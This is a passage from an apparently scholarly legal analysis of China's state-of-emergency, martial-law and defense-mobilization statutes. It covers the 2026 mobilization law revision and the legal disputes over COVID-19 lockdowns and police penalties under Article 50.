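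| Must the authorities report to a legislature? | Yes. Governments file their decisions with the people's congress standing committee at their level and report afterwards (Art. 16) | No rule | No rule |
| Which rights can the state never restrict? | None listed | None listed | None listed |

The last column is nearly empty. Ordinary response is the mildest of the three regimes but has the clearest duty to report to a legislature, although a state of emergency could restrict rights much more severely. The general safeguards in the 2007 law, such as proportionality and compensation for seized property, might continue to apply during a state of emergency because nothing in Article 69 suspends them. But the article does not settle the point, and special rules from the Standing Committee could override them.

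The term "state of emergency" also spread to other legislation before any national statute defined it. In 2005, for example, the legislature made it an offense to disobey official orders issued in a state of emergency.

### How Jiang would have bound emergency power

Jiang's article describes in detail what a fuller law might have contained. Jiang accepts that governments need extra power in a crisis, but rejects the common justification that the survival of the state outranks individual rights. Jiang instead starts from the state's basic duty to protect lives and property. A government may restrict some rights for that purpose, just as a ship's crew may throw cargo overboard to keep the ship afloat.

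Because this power is easy to abuse, Jiang wanted the law to control it at every stage. Jiang proposed a strict definition of a state of emergency, so that officials could not declare one at will or use vague wording as an excuse for doing nothing. The law would also regulate each step, from the initial request through approval and announcement to extension, termination and later review. If an emergency forced another body to act in place of the one with the power to decide, the latter would have to confirm the decision afterwards.

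Jiang wanted the law to specify which powers go with which measures once an emergency has begun, and when officials may use them, so that governments would not receive a "blank check". Some discretion is unavoidable, but officials should use it for a stated purpose, follow rules such as proportionality and have their decisions reviewed afterwards. Citizens should be able to seek a remedy, usually once the emergency is over.

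Jiang drew many of these ideas from foreign law. In Taiwan, a president who declares martial law in an urgent situation must ask the legislature to confirm it within a month. In France, people under emergency restrictions can challenge them in an administrative court, and the restrictions lapse if the courts miss their deadlines. On rights, Jiang looked to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China had signed but not ratified. The treaty protects certain rights even in an emergency, including the right to life and freedom from torture and slavery.

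Jiang disagreed with how the Constitution assigns the power to declare an emergency. The Constitution divides the power by territory, while Jiang would have divided it mainly by cause. The Standing Committee would generally declare emergencies that arose from war, political turmoil or social unrest, and the government would generally declare those that arose from natural disasters and disease. Dividing the power by cause seems to match the decision to the danger better, because a government has the most to gain from declaring a political emergency. It would have been less useful in a crisis whose cause was unclear or disputed.

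### Was ordinary law enough?

The drafters had good reasons to put ordinary response first. Accidents and disasters were killing people every year, and no one had declared a state of emergency. *就《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》答问*, a question-and-answer guide to the 2007 law on Jilin University's website, reports that China already had 35 laws, 37 administrative regulations and 55 departmental rules on emergencies. Officials still lacked a common framework, which the 2007 law provided.

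The claim that the Constitution and the Martial Law were enough for a state of emergency is much weaker. The reason for the 2004 amendment was that martial law did not fit an epidemic like SARS, so the Martial Law could not cover the next one. The existing statutes were probably sufficient for a riot, but they provided no procedure or powers for a nuclear accident or a pandemic that ordinary measures could not control.

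The 2007 law does not list extraordinary powers in advance, which arguably gives citizens some protection, because officials cannot use such powers until the Standing Committee has approved them. But the Standing Committee would be writing the rules under pressure, with no minimum standard of rights to follow. Li Yizhuang (2008), in *论紧急状态下公民基本权利救济机制的完善*, was still calling for legal limits on emergency power and better remedies for citizens the year after the law passed.

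The gap may also have made a declaration less likely. In *论我国紧急状态法制的重构*, Lin Hongchao and Kong Liangcheng (2020) argued that the change of course left the constitutional regime without the legislation it needed, which constrained the state's ability to declare an emergency. They proposed splitting the 2007 law into a State of Emergency Law, with a lower threshold for declarations, and a separate law on emergency management. Their explanation is plausible, since a declaration under Article 69 would have political drawbacks and would not immediately provide a list of new powers. A simpler explanation is that the 2007 law already gave officials very broad powers, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

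A more basic doubt is how much any statute would achieve. Where courts and legislatures rarely restrain the government in normal times, emergency rules may not restrain it much either. *States of Exception in an Exceptional state* (deLisle, 2010), a study of China's emergency powers law written for a comparative book on Asia, points to this difficulty in its title, which plays on "state of exception", the term in legal theory for when a government steps outside the normal legal order.

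Even so, the case for a separate statute seems stronger, at least for a short one on procedure. In 1989, members of the Standing Committee who wanted to review martial law had no way to force a meeting. A fixed deadline for the committee to confirm or end a declaration would have given them a way, though it would not have guaranteed a different result.

Jiang also warned that, without a basic statute on states of emergency, a crisis in a field that had no special emergency law would leave officials with no law to follow. The 2007 law removed much of this danger for ordinary response because its four categories of incident are so broad, but the danger remained for a crisis that had outgrown ordinary measures. A severe AI crisis could well end up in that position, with a general test for declaring a state of emergency but no extraordinary measures designed for such a crisis. This is an inference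 from the structure of the law, and the drafters did not discuss it.

Later reforms did not revive the abandoned bill. Caixin's *In Depth* (2020) reported that the legislature planned to amend the Emergency Response Law in 2020 after experts questioned the legality of blanket lockdowns. When the State Council's representative presented the revision to the NPC Standing Committee in December 2021, the official explanation listed six problems to fix, including poor information reporting and unclear protection for individual rights, but not the lack of a state of emergency statute. As of December 2026, there was no public sign that such a statute had returned to a national legislative plan.

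## Mobilization and national security statutes, 2010 to 2020

After 2007 the state of emergency still had no statute of its own, but mobilization for national defense got one in 2010. The National Defense Mobilization Law sets out in detail what officials may demand from people, companies and property owners. The National Security Law of 2015 covers both mobilization and the state of emergency in a single article. In 2020 the legislature revised the National Defense Law and widened the grounds for mobilization, and in 2026 it added the wider grounds to the National Defense Mobilization Law.

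### The grounds for mobilization in 2010

The NPC Standing Committee adopted the Mobilization Law on February 26, 2010. In *Is There Still a Need for War Time Mobilization*, Cheng (2010) found it striking that China was preparing for a long war when planners elsewhere expected conventional conflicts to end in days or weeks.

According to Chinascope's *Xinhua*, a summary of a news agency report, Sun Zhenping of the Standing Committee's legislative staff told a press conference that mobilization was meant for responding to both war and emergencies. Article 16 of the law accordingly requires mobilization plans and emergency response plans to fit together in command, use of forces, information and support.

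Article 16 coordinates the plans but does not change the conditions for mobilization. Under Article 8 of the NPC Standing Committee's 2010 text, the country may mobilize when its sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security comes under threat. An earthquake or an epidemic would justify mobilization only if it threatened one of those four interests. Only security might be read broadly enough to cover such an event, and the law does not define it.

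The test is otherwise easy to meet. A threat is enough, even if no attack has begun, and the text does not mention a foreign enemy or any other culprit. Unlike a state of emergency, mobilization does not require ordinary measures to have failed first. Article 14 requires the authorities to lift the mobilization measures once the threat has gone, through the same procedure used to start them. The law sets no time limit on mobilization and requires no vote to continue it.

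### Who runs a mobilization

The 2010 law kept the constitutional division of roles and put the State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly in charge of mobilization work. They set policy, proposed mobilization to the Standing Committee and carried it out after the president's order. A National Defense Mobilization Committee under them coordinated civilian ministries and military departments.

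Mobilization also includes peacetime preparation. Xinhua's *China's National Defense in 2010* (2011), the text of a government white paper, described the guiding principles of mobilization as combining peacetime needs with wartime needs and military purposes with civilian ones. The 2010 law required governments to draw up mobilization plans and collect statistics on the resources they could call on. It also required certain construction projects and products, which the State Council and the commission list in a catalogue, to meet defense requirements from the design stage.

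Article 9 of the 2010 law already contained the shortcut for urgent cases, which lets the State Council and the commission act at once against a direct threat and report to the Standing Committee at the same time. It is unclear which powers this shortcut covers. Requisition, compulsory service and the control of industries become available only "after the state decides to carry out national defense mobilization" (国家决定实施国防动员后). On a strict reading, officials cannot use those powers until the Standing Committee has decided, and the shortcut covers little more than preparation. On a looser reading, an urgent decision by the two bodies counts as a decision of the state.

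The looser reading seems more likely to prevail in a crisis, because the shortcut would otherwise be nearly useless. That reading would let the two bodies use most of the law's powers nationwide before any legislator voted. The Standing Committee would learn of the measures at once, which is better than under martial law in 1989, but it would have no deadline for approving or ending them.

### Labor and property

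After a mobilization order, governments at county level and above can require people to perform defense service (国防勤务), which covers support for military operations, the prevention and relief of war disasters, and help in keeping public order. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 are liable, but the age limits do not apply to technical specialists who perform particular tasks in their field. Those exempt include pregnant and nursing women, anyone too ill to serve, and people who work in compulsory education or in institutions such as nurseries and homes for the elderly.

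Article 51 also requires organizations to form and train specialist teams in peacetime, including those in transport, post, telecommunications, health, food supply, energy, civilian nuclear power and the news media. During a mobilization, the military commands the people who support combat operations, and local governments command the rest. People on defense service keep their normal wages and benefits, and those without an employer receive a subsidy from the county government.

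Someone who refuses to serve first gets an order to comply by a deadline. If they still refuse, the county government can compel them to serve, and the law allows criminal prosecution in serious cases. The Martial Law lets officials restrict what people do but does not let them compel people to work.

Governments may requisition civilian resources only after the state has decided to mobilize, and only if its reserves cannot meet the need in time. Article 54 defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organizations or individuals own or use. The definition plainly covers a warehouse or a fleet of trucks, but data and software are much harder to fit under it because every item listed is physical.

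Under the law, the army, the armed police and the militia must submit their requisition needs to the local government, which organizes the requisition, registers the property and gives the owner a receipt. The Library of Congress' *China* (2010) noted that the law "has been described as giving broad powers to the military", but that description overstates the military's power to requisition. Under martial law, however, a commander on the spot can requisition property directly in a very urgent case.

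Homes and the necessities of daily life are exempt from requisition. If the military needs a building or vehicle altered, the state pays for the work. Afterwards the government must restore the property's original function and return it, and must compensate the owner for direct economic losses or for anything it cannot repair or return. The State Council and the Central Military Commission can make separate rules on requisition and temporary controls for military exercises and training, so the armed forces can sometimes obtain civilian property without a mobilization order.

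### Industry and communications

Companies with mobilization tasks must keep the equipment, materials and technology they would need to switch to military production or expand it. After a mobilization order, they must fulfill military contracts on time. Their suppliers of energy, materials, equipment and components must serve them before other customers. The state compensates companies for direct economic losses from these production tasks, and the authorities can fine those that deliberately delay.

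The most sweeping powers are the special measures (特别措施) in Article 63. Wherever mobilization is under way, the authorities may:

- impose controls on finance, transport, post, telecommunications, publishing, broadcasting, information networks, energy and water, health care, food and commerce;
- restrict where, when and how people move, and which goods and vehicles may enter or leave an area;
- introduce special working arrangements in government bodies and companies;
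- give the armed forces priority in transport;
- take any other special measures that they need.

The law does not define "controls" (管制). For an information network, they could plausibly range from an order to carry official messages to a complete shutdown. The exact meaning matters less because the list ends with a catch-all, which officials could usually rely on for a measure that did not fit another heading.

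The State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly decide on special measures, whether these cover the whole country or part of one province. This power has no territorial limit like the one on the State Council's power in a state of emergency. The Standing Committee votes on whether to mobilize but does not decide which industries the authorities then control.

The mobilization law sets few limits on special measures. Officials must keep to the area and period set in the decision and end the measures promptly when they are no longer necessary. The law has no general rule of proportionality. It provides compensation for losses from requisition and military production but not from special measures, so a company that lost its network connection for a month might have no claim under it.

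### Crisis control in the National Security Law of 2015

The National Security Law, which the Standing Committee adopted on July 1, 2015, consists mostly of principles and general duties. Articles 62 to 68 deal with crisis control (危机管控) and apply to events that endanger national security. Article 2 defines national security very broadly, to include the political system, sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, public welfare, sustainable economic and social development and "other major interests" of the state. Threats may come from inside or outside the country.

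Article 62 calls for a unified system of crisis control, and Article 63 describes how it works in a major event (重大事件). Central departments and local governments activate their emergency plans and take control measures under the "unified deployment" of the central leading body for national security. The law does not name this body, but in practice it is the Central National Security Commission, a Communist Party organ set up in late 2013 and chaired by Xi Jinping. The departments must still act according to law, so the article gives them no new powers. But a Party body coordinates the response from the start, before anyone considers an exceptional regime.

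Article 64 covers especially major events (特别重大事件) that require a state of emergency, a state of war, or general or partial mobilization. The NPC, its Standing Committee or the State Council decides on these measures, each acting within the powers and procedures set by the Constitution and other laws. The article does not list martial law, which is consistent with the official explanation in 2004 that a state of emergency already includes it.

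Article 64 therefore creates no new power to declare anything. It also sets no test of its own for when an exceptional regime is "needed", so the tests in the Emergency Response Law and the 2010 mobilization law continued to apply.

Article 64 adds a common starting point for states of emergency and mobilization. The same event can lead to either or both, and the law does not put them in order, so someone has to choose between them before the right state organ can act. Article 64 does not give that choice to the Party, but Article 4 places all national security work under Party leadership, and Article 5 makes the central leading body responsible for decisions and coordination. This suggests that the Central National Security Commission, or the top leaders who sit on it, would choose the regime and then pass the formal decision to the state.

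Once the state has declared an emergency or war, or has decided to mobilize, Article 65 lets the responsible agencies take special measures that restrict rights or impose extra duties, as long as they act under existing laws or Standing Committee rules. After a mobilization order, agencies can use the long list of measures in the 2010 law, but there is still no such list specifically for a state of emergency.

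Article 66 is the main safeguard. Its proportionality rule is close to the one in the Emergency Response Law, including the duty to choose the option that best protects people's rights. The rule matters more here because it removes most of the doubt about whether proportionality still applies during a state of emergency, at least when the emergency endangers national security, and because it supplies the general rule that the mobilization statute lacked.

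Under Articles 67 and 68, agencies must report a crisis accurately and promptly, and the authorities must inform the public through a unified channel. Once the authorities have controlled or removed the threat, they must promptly lift the control measures, but neither article has a rule for ending the underlying declaration.

None of these articles specifies who enforces the limits. They give courts no role, require no report to the Standing Committee and list no rights that the state may never restrict. The proportionality rule is better than no rule, but it depends mainly on the agencies it binds to restrain themselves.

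### "Development interests" and the National Defense Law of 2020

On December 26, 2020, the NPC Standing Committee revised the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense*, effective January 1, 2021. The revision added "development interests" (发展利益) to the four interests in Article 47 that can justify mobilization when endangered. The phrase also appears in Article 2, which in the Chinese text extends the law's scope to military activities to defend development interests and to related work in politics, the economy, diplomacy, technology and education.

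The revision widened the reasons for mobilizing but kept the division of powers over war and mobilization found in the 2009 version of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense*.

It is hard to tell how much the phrase widens the scope for mobilization. Sovereignty and territorial integrity have fairly settled meanings, but a country's development can suffer from a trade embargo, a financial panic, a lost source of computer chips or the closure of a shipping route. 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), a Taiwanese analysis of the 2026 mobilization law, read the same phrase in that law as extending mobilization to overseas interests, economic development and the security of technology supply chains. The reading is plausible, and nothing in Article 47 rules it out.

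Within the 2020 law, the best justification for the phrase "development interests" is Article 6, which commits China to a defensive national defense policy. An official could fairly argue that mobilizing to protect those interests still means responding to a threat, not pursuing economic gains by force. But Article 6 also endorses "active defense" and does not limit which economic harms count as threats. The Standing Committee's vote is formally a stronger check, but it is weak if the Party leadership has already decided.

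For more than five years, the Defense Law allowed mobilization to protect development interests "in accordance with the Constitution and other laws", while the 2010 Mobilization Law still listed only four interests, which did not include development. The difference probably mattered little for a formal order, because the Standing Committee decides on mobilization and can also interpret both statutes. It mattered more in urgent cases, because only the Mobilization Law allowed the State Council and the Central Military Commission to act before the committee decided.

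### The 2026 revision of the Mobilization Law

The mismatch ended on October 1, 2026, when a full revision of the Mobilization Law took effect. 人民日报, the Party's main newspaper, published the text in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The revised law includes development interests in both the ordinary trigger (Article 13) and the urgent procedure (Article 14), so a direct threat to them can now justify immediate measures before the Standing Committee decides.

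In *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources in Case of War* (2026), the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine called the wider grounds the key change and thought the law applied above all to a major conflict, particularly over Taiwan. In *China revises mobilization law for ‘national unification’* (2026), Taipei Times quoted an official who tied the revision to Xi's "historic mission of national unification". Both readings come from sources with strong reasons to watch for signs of war. They may well be right about the purpose, but a conflict over Taiwan would already have met the 2010 test because it would involve sovereignty and unity. The new phrase matters more for crises that are mainly economic or technological.

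Chinese officials presented the revision as an update. The official explanation of the April draft (hosted by NPC Observer, 2026) attributed it to changes in global security and military reform. The Party had decided in 2019 to reorganize mobilization work, and in October 2021 the Standing Committee temporarily changed how parts of the 2010 law applied, on the understanding that it would amend the statute once the reforms had matured. The explanation lists the main changes but does not mention development interests. In an October interview on the NPC Standing Committee's revision, Xu Kui, a professor at China's National Defense University, defended it more generally, saying the law should let the state gather resources quickly while strictly limiting how officials use their power.

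The new text also drops the sentence that gave the State Council and the Central Military Commission joint leadership of mobilization work, though they still propose mobilization and organize it after an order. Under Article 17, the National Defense Mobilization Committee now works "under the centralized and unified leadership" of the Party's Central Committee, and its local branches work under local Party committees. Like the National Security Law, the statute openly places Party leadership above the state bodies that carry out the work.

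Lawmakers made several important additions after the April draft, including a definition of mobilization. Article 2 now describes it as converting economic and social strength into defense strength in response to a threat to one of the five interests. This definition is in tension with the broad trigger. A banking crisis might threaten development interests, but it is not obvious how building up defense strength would help. A cautious official or a skeptical member of the Standing Committee could therefore cite the definition to argue that mobilization is the wrong tool for a purely civilian crisis.

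The chapter on requisition changed too. The NPC Standing Committee's April draft covered only requisition (征用), in which the state uses property and later returns it. The final chapter's title adds expropriation (征收), which, as 愛傳媒 pointed out, is a compulsory transfer of ownership. The change is therefore serious for property owners, even though the title still includes compensation.

Other changes reflect how the economy has developed since 2010. Suppliers of technology, data and software must now give priority to military production, alongside suppliers of energy and equipment. Article 7 calls for a system to collect and use data closely related to mobilization, and Article 8 calls for mobilization forces in "emerging fields", which Xu said include artificial intelligence. In the same interview, Li Weihai of the China University of Political Science and Law said mobilization now extended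 to data support, the allocation of computing power and network protection. Both articles are short and do not spell out compulsory powers, so Li's description probably reflects the law's aims rather than what officials can already order.

The authorities also gained better access to information. People and organizations that receive a mobilization survey must now answer truthfully, completely and on time. After an order, the mobilization committee's office can, with the approval of the committee at the same level, directly collect information it cannot get through normal statistical channels. The pool of potential recruits, which the old chapter limited to reserve personnel, now also includes specialists in the militia and people who have registered for military service. Li described this as a shift from selecting people by status to selecting them by ability.

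The revision did little to settle what counts as an emergency outside war. Article 4 still calls for mobilization to connect with emergency response, but the detailed rule on coordinating the two is now Article 53, in the chapter on war disasters. It requires governments and military bodies to coordinate their plans, command, specialist forces, information and supplies to improve prevention and relief for such disasters. Sun's 2010 claim that the law also served ordinary emergencies therefore has some support in the general provisions, but less in the operative rules.

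### Which triggers need a hostile actor

Some regimes' tests require an enemy or a crowd, while others depend only on the danger. Some also require that ordinary measures be inadequate. Both differences matter when the cause of a crisis is unclear. The table compares the texts as of December 2026.

| Regime | What must happen | Does the text require a hostile actor? | Must ordinary measures be inadequate? |
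|---|---|---|---|
| State of war, when the Standing Committee decides | Armed aggression, or a treaty duty of common defense against it | Yes | No |
| Martial law | Turmoil, riot or serious disturbance | People must be causing disorder, but they need not be a foreign enemy | Yes |
| Mobilization | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests | No | No |
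| State of emergency | An especially serious incident that causes grave danger | No | Yes |
| Crisis control under Article 63 of the National Security Law | A major event that endangers national security | No | No |

After war, martial law is the clearest case of a power that depends on human conflict. Article 2 of the NPC Standing Committee's 1996 statute requires unrest, so a disaster without it would not qualify, however many people it killed. An epidemic, a flood or a reactor failure could, however, justify a state of emergency without anyone intending harm, if ordinary measures could not control the danger.

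It is less clear whether mobilization is limited to armed conflict. Its trigger mentions only a threat, and a natural hazard or a technical failure can threaten a country's security in the everyday sense of the word. But the rest of the statute suggests armed conflict, since it has chapters on military production and war disasters and defines mobilization in terms of defense strength. The text probably permits mobilization without an enemy, but leaders who used it that way would be stretching a law whose powers mostly serve the armed forces.

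These differences suggest that the same AI-related damage could fall under different legal regimes depending on who or what caused it. If a foreign government used an AI system to attack the power grid, the attack would easily meet the mobilization test. If an AI system caused the same damage with no one directing it, a state of emergency would fit better, but only after ordinary measures had proved inadequate. In the first hours, officials might not know which case they faced. They would then be tempted to use the mobilization statute, because it requires less proof and already contains the powers they would need.

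## COVID-19: a national emergency without a declaration, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022 China imposed some of the world's strictest COVID-19 lockdowns, but no state organ declared a state of emergency. The epidemic was the hardest test so far of Article 69 of the 2007 Emergency Response Law, which made a declaration a last resort. The authorities relied on ordinary emergency response even when they confined all of Wuhan's residents to their homes. Yet police enforced lockdown orders under a clause that applies only in a "state of emergency", and lawyers still disagree about whether this was lawful.

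### Who ordered the lockdowns

Hubei province started a Level II response on January 22, 2020. The next day Wuhan's epidemic command center shut down all public transport, including outbound trains and flights. Pils (2020) writes in *China's Response to the Coronavirus Pandemic* that residents had only a few hours' warning. The China Story, a website on Chinese affairs, reports that every mainland province declared Level I, the highest level, between January 23 and 29.

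On the night of February 10–11, the Wuhan command center ordered every residential block closed immediately. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19, a comparative project on pandemic law, reports that another notice two days later allowed each block a single entrance, with inspectors on duty around the clock. District governments carried out the order, which in practice locked residents into their apartments.

Officially, all of this was ordinary emergency response. With the State Council's approval, the National Health Commission classified COVID-19 as a Class B disease under the infectious diseases law but applied the control measures for Class A, the category for the most dangerous diseases. On February 7 Shanghai's municipal legislature called for the strictest control measures, citing the infectious diseases law, the Emergency Response Law and the 2003 regulations on public health emergencies as its legal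 basis.

In practice, authorities often went further than these laws allowed. Wang and Chen found that little of what local authorities did in the first weeks complied with national law. Many orders came from temporary command centers, usually led by the head of the local government. The China Story questioned whether these orders were binding, because such bodies have no power to make local government rules. An official on the NPC Standing Committee's legal staff said that some local measures, such as blocking roads and sealing people's doors, were neither lawful nor reasonable.

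That comment appears in Guo Feng (2020), *构建我国疫情防控法律体系的探讨*, an article on epidemic law by a deputy head of the Supreme People's Court's research office. Guo generally defends the government's response, but in effect concedes that the law had left two points unclear by proposing legislation to settle them: the legal status of the State Council's joint epidemic mechanism, which brought together 32 departments, and the force of the documents it issued.

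The NPC Standing Committee could have declared a state of emergency when it met on February 24, 2020, while Wuhan was still sealed. At that meeting it postponed the NPC's annual session, which had been due to open on March 5 and was eventually held in shortened form in late May. The committee's chairman, Li Zhanshu, told members that China already had a full set of laws on epidemic control and public health. Wang and Chen add that local legislatures had closed without any formal announcement and that people could not physically get to the courts. The Constitution was formally in normal operation, but the bodies meant to supervise the government were largely shut.

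Officials took the same approach two years later in Shanghai. The city went into lockdown at the end of March 2022, and most residents spent weeks confined to their homes. *The Shanghai Lockdown and the Politics of Zero-Covid in China* (Yang, 2023) puts the lockdown's length at two months. Because Shanghai ranks as a province, a citywide state of emergency would have required a decision by the Standing Committee. Neither the committee nor the State Council declared a state of emergency for all or part of the city before China abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022.

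### "Wartime" orders

Some local governments described their measures in wartime terms. On February 12, 2020, the command center of Zhangwan, a district of Shiyan in Hubei, announced "wartime control" (战时管制). It sealed every residential building for an initial 14 days and let people out only if they worked in epidemic control or essential services. Police would detain anyone who forced their way through. Officials in Beijing's Fengtai district and in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, also spoke of wartime measures during outbreaks that summer.

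The word "wartime" gave these officials no extra powers, because no local body can declare a state of war or order mobilization. Any legal basis for the Zhangwan order had to come from the ordinary laws on emergencies and infectious diseases.

The order did not fit those laws well. Under Article 41 of the infectious diseases law then in force, a county-level government could isolate people at places where a Class A case had occurred, and had to report this to the next level up for approval. But Zhangwan confined households in every building, whether or not anyone there was infected. Zhangwan's best defense would be the Emergency Response Law, which let officials seal dangerous places, control traffic and take "other control measures". Such measures still had to meet the law's proportionality rule, although Pils considers the rule a weak constraint because it only requires officials to choose,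 from the "available" options, the one that best protects rights.

The wartime label was mainly a political message. Official propaganda called the whole campaign a "People's War" against the virus, and Pils links the phrase to a political system that is always on a war footing against enemies at home and abroad. The practical question was how police could punish people who disobeyed.

### The dispute over Article 50

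The police usually relied on Article 50 of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which covers offenses too minor for criminal prosecution. Among other things, the article punishes people who refuse to carry out decisions or orders that a people's government lawfully issues in a state of emergency (紧急状态). At the time, the penalty was a warning or a fine of up to 200 yuan, or in serious cases five to ten days' detention with a possible fine of up to 500 yuan.

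NPC Observer explains why the police preferred this clause. The crime of obstructing the control of infectious diseases applies only to defendants who spread the virus or created a serious risk of spreading it, so it would not cover a healthy person who refused a test. Police can also apply Article 50 themselves, without the evidence and procedure a criminal trial requires. Neither the infectious diseases law nor the Emergency Response Law had its own penalty for individuals who broke epidemic rules, so without Article 50 most violations would have gone unpunished.

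#### Tong Zhiwei's objection

Tong Zhiwei, a professor of constitutional law in Shanghai, challenged this practice in an open letter in May 2022. He argued that "state of emergency" in Article 50 means the same thing as in the Constitution. Neither of the bodies with the power to declare one had done so, and he concluded that the police therefore had no right to use the clause against people who broke COVID rules.

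The letter also attacked the lockdown measures themselves. According to the South China Morning Post's *Stop Shanghai’s Covid-prevention excesses, academics urge in online appeal*, Tong said that no law let officials send a whole building into central quarantine because of one positive case, or make residents hand over their keys. Censors removed the letter within hours, and his account, which had more than 400,000 followers, was suspended on the social media site Weibo.

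The newspaper's *China's harsh zero-Covid measures risk eroding trust in the rule of law* reported that several legal experts also questioned the forced removal of residents who had tested negative. In Lincoln Daily News' *Shanghai disease control officer lays down law defending quarantine measures* (2022), a Shanghai disease control official defended the quarantine rules, saying that people who shared a kitchen or bathroom with a positive case counted as close contacts and that officials considered each building's circumstances. This public health justification did not answer Tong's point about who had the authority.

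#### What the drafters meant

The timing of Article 50 supports Tong. Article 50 first appeared in a bill in October 2004, seven months after the constitutional amendment, and the Standing Committee adopted its final form in August 2005. In a commentary published that year, the committee's legislative staff described the 2004 amendment and then immediately explained that Article 50 would preserve order and protect people in states of emergency.

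Scholars on the other side rely on the history of the abandoned State of Emergency Law, for which NPC Observer cites Lin Hongchao and Kong Liangcheng. The State Council drafted that bill and the public security bill at around the same time. These scholars argue that the drafters wrote Article 50 to enforce the State of Emergency Law, so it should also cover the graded levels of ordinary response that replaced that bill's "states of emergency". The draft is unpublished, so nobody outside the government can check this.

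The 2007 law gives this reading some support. Its Article 66 said that the police should punish people who disobeyed a local government's emergency orders, if their conduct was a public security offense. That provision would have had more practical effect if the "state of emergency" offense applied during ordinary response. But it could work without that offense, because Article 50 also punishes obstructing officials and breaking through police cordons, neither of which requires a state of emergency.

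Tong's reading seems stronger. Even if the drafting history is correct, it shows only that the drafters of Article 50 were thinking of a bill written to implement the constitutional state of emergency. When the Standing Committee adopted the Emergency Response Law, it used "emergency incident" for the events that governments handle through ordinary response and kept "state of emergency" for the exceptional regime in Article 69. Article 69 would make little sense if the two terms meant the same thing.

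A general rule of interpretation supports the same conclusion. In a 2015 tax case, the Supreme People's Court said that when a statute has several possible meanings, the one that favors the private party should be considered first. In a dispute over a police penalty, this rule would favor the person punished.

#### What the police and courts did

Police were already following the broad reading long before COVID-19. In a 2021 article that NPC Observer summarizes, Xie Mingrui studied almost 1,900 police decisions that cited Article 50 between 2013 and early 2020. The events treated as states of emergency ranged from the African swine fever outbreak of 2018 to typhoon warnings. Xie found that police and courts commonly applied the clause even when the risk was heightened but predictable. These findings show that the broad reading was widespread, but they don't establish that it was correct.

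Most courts that considered the question sided with the police. In a 2019 case in Sichuan, the police had detained a woman for ten days for burning mulberry branches at the edge of a forest during a local fire ban. The court upheld the penalty, reasoning that governments at every level may issue orders in response to disasters, accidents, public health crises and other emergencies in their areas. It said Article 50 should not be limited to "national-level" states of emergency. The appeal court repeated the passage word for word.

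This reasoning starts from the need to make government orders effective, which is a legitimate concern during a wildfire season. But it means the words "state of emergency" restrict very little, because a local government can find some heightened risk behind many of its orders. At least one court did set a limit. In 2020 a Shanxi court ruled that police could not use Article 50 against someone who had removed guardrails to reach the bank of the Yellow River, because a local notice on managing the waterway was not an order issued in a state of emergency.

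National authorities endorsed the broad reading for COVID-19. In 2020 the Supreme People's Court, the national procuratorate, and the ministries of public security and justice jointly issued *Opinions on Punishing Criminal and Illegal Activities*, which approved using Article 50 against people who obstructed epidemic control without committing a crime. In summer 2022 the procuratorate and the Ministry of Public Security published two model cases. In one, Shanghai police had fined and detained a resident who repeatedly ignored testing and isolation orders. In the other, a traveler had checked into a Wuxi hotel with a health code registered to a friend's phone number, and both the traveler and the hotel manager received warnings.

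The clause also requires that a "people's government" issued the order lawfully, a condition that received less attention. A case from Sanmenxia, a city in Henan, shows why it matters. In May 2022 a resident named Chen argued with security guards at the gate of a housing compound, where visitors and residents had to scan a code to enter. The police penalized Chen, who appealed to the city government, calling the argument a private quarrel and denying any intention of defying decisions made in a state of emergency. The scanning rule came from the city's epidemic command headquarters. If such a body is not itself a people's government, Article 50 may not cover its orders even on the broad reading.

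#### The 2025 revision

Some scholars argued that the legislature had quietly accepted the police's interpretation, since it amended the law in 2012 without changing Article 50. NPC Observer rejects this argument because there is no record that the Standing Committee knew by then how the police were using the clause, and because the 2012 amendment only brought the law into line with another statute.

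The legislature knew about the problem after 2020. NPC Observer reported in 2022 that deputies had submitted sixteen bills to amend the law since the pandemic began. At least one would have changed the offense to disobeying lawful government orders "in emergency response situations", which would clearly have covered a lockdown under ordinary law.

The Standing Committee adopted a full revision of the law on June 27, 2025, after three readings. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, was the principal drafter, according to NPC Observer's *Public Security Administration Punishments Law of the People’s Republic of China*. In the NPC Standing Committee's revised text, which took effect on January 1, 2026, the offense is in Article 61 and still requires a "state of emergency". A side-by-side comparison on a local police website, *《中华人民共和国治安管理处罚法》（2012版 VS 2025版）新旧对照表*, shows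 that the wording of the offense is identical and that only the maximum fines rose, from 200 to 500 yuan in ordinary cases and from 500 to 1,000 yuan in serious ones.

Lawmakers added checkpoints to the clause on breaking through police cordons, which is in the same list of offenses, so they did not simply overlook the article. Supporters of the broad reading can now say that the legislature kept the wording after years of public controversy, which is better evidence of acceptance than its silence in 2012. Tong's supporters can reply that the Standing Committee could have written "emergency response" into the law and did not. The fines are now higher, but the dispute is still open as of December 2026.

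### The missing treaty obligation

International law gave China little reason to declare a state of emergency. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend some rights in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only after they have officially proclaimed the emergency. The measures may go no further than the situation strictly requires. The state must also tell the other parties, through the UN secretary-general, which rights it has suspended and why.

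China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so Article 4 does not bind it on the mainland. Wang and Chen found no formal notice that China was suspending its obligations under any treaty during the pandemic.

Even if China had ratified the covenant, it could have imposed some lockdowns without proclaiming an emergency, because the covenant allows necessary restrictions on freedom of movement to protect public health. But it would have had to justify much harsher measures, such as confining the residents of whole districts to their apartments, either as necessary restrictions or under Article 4.

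### Why no one declared a state of emergency

Neither the Standing Committee nor the State Council appears to have published a reason for not declaring a state of emergency. Wang and Chen call the decision puzzling. The powers officials used and the way they described the law are well documented, but any account of their motives is conjecture.

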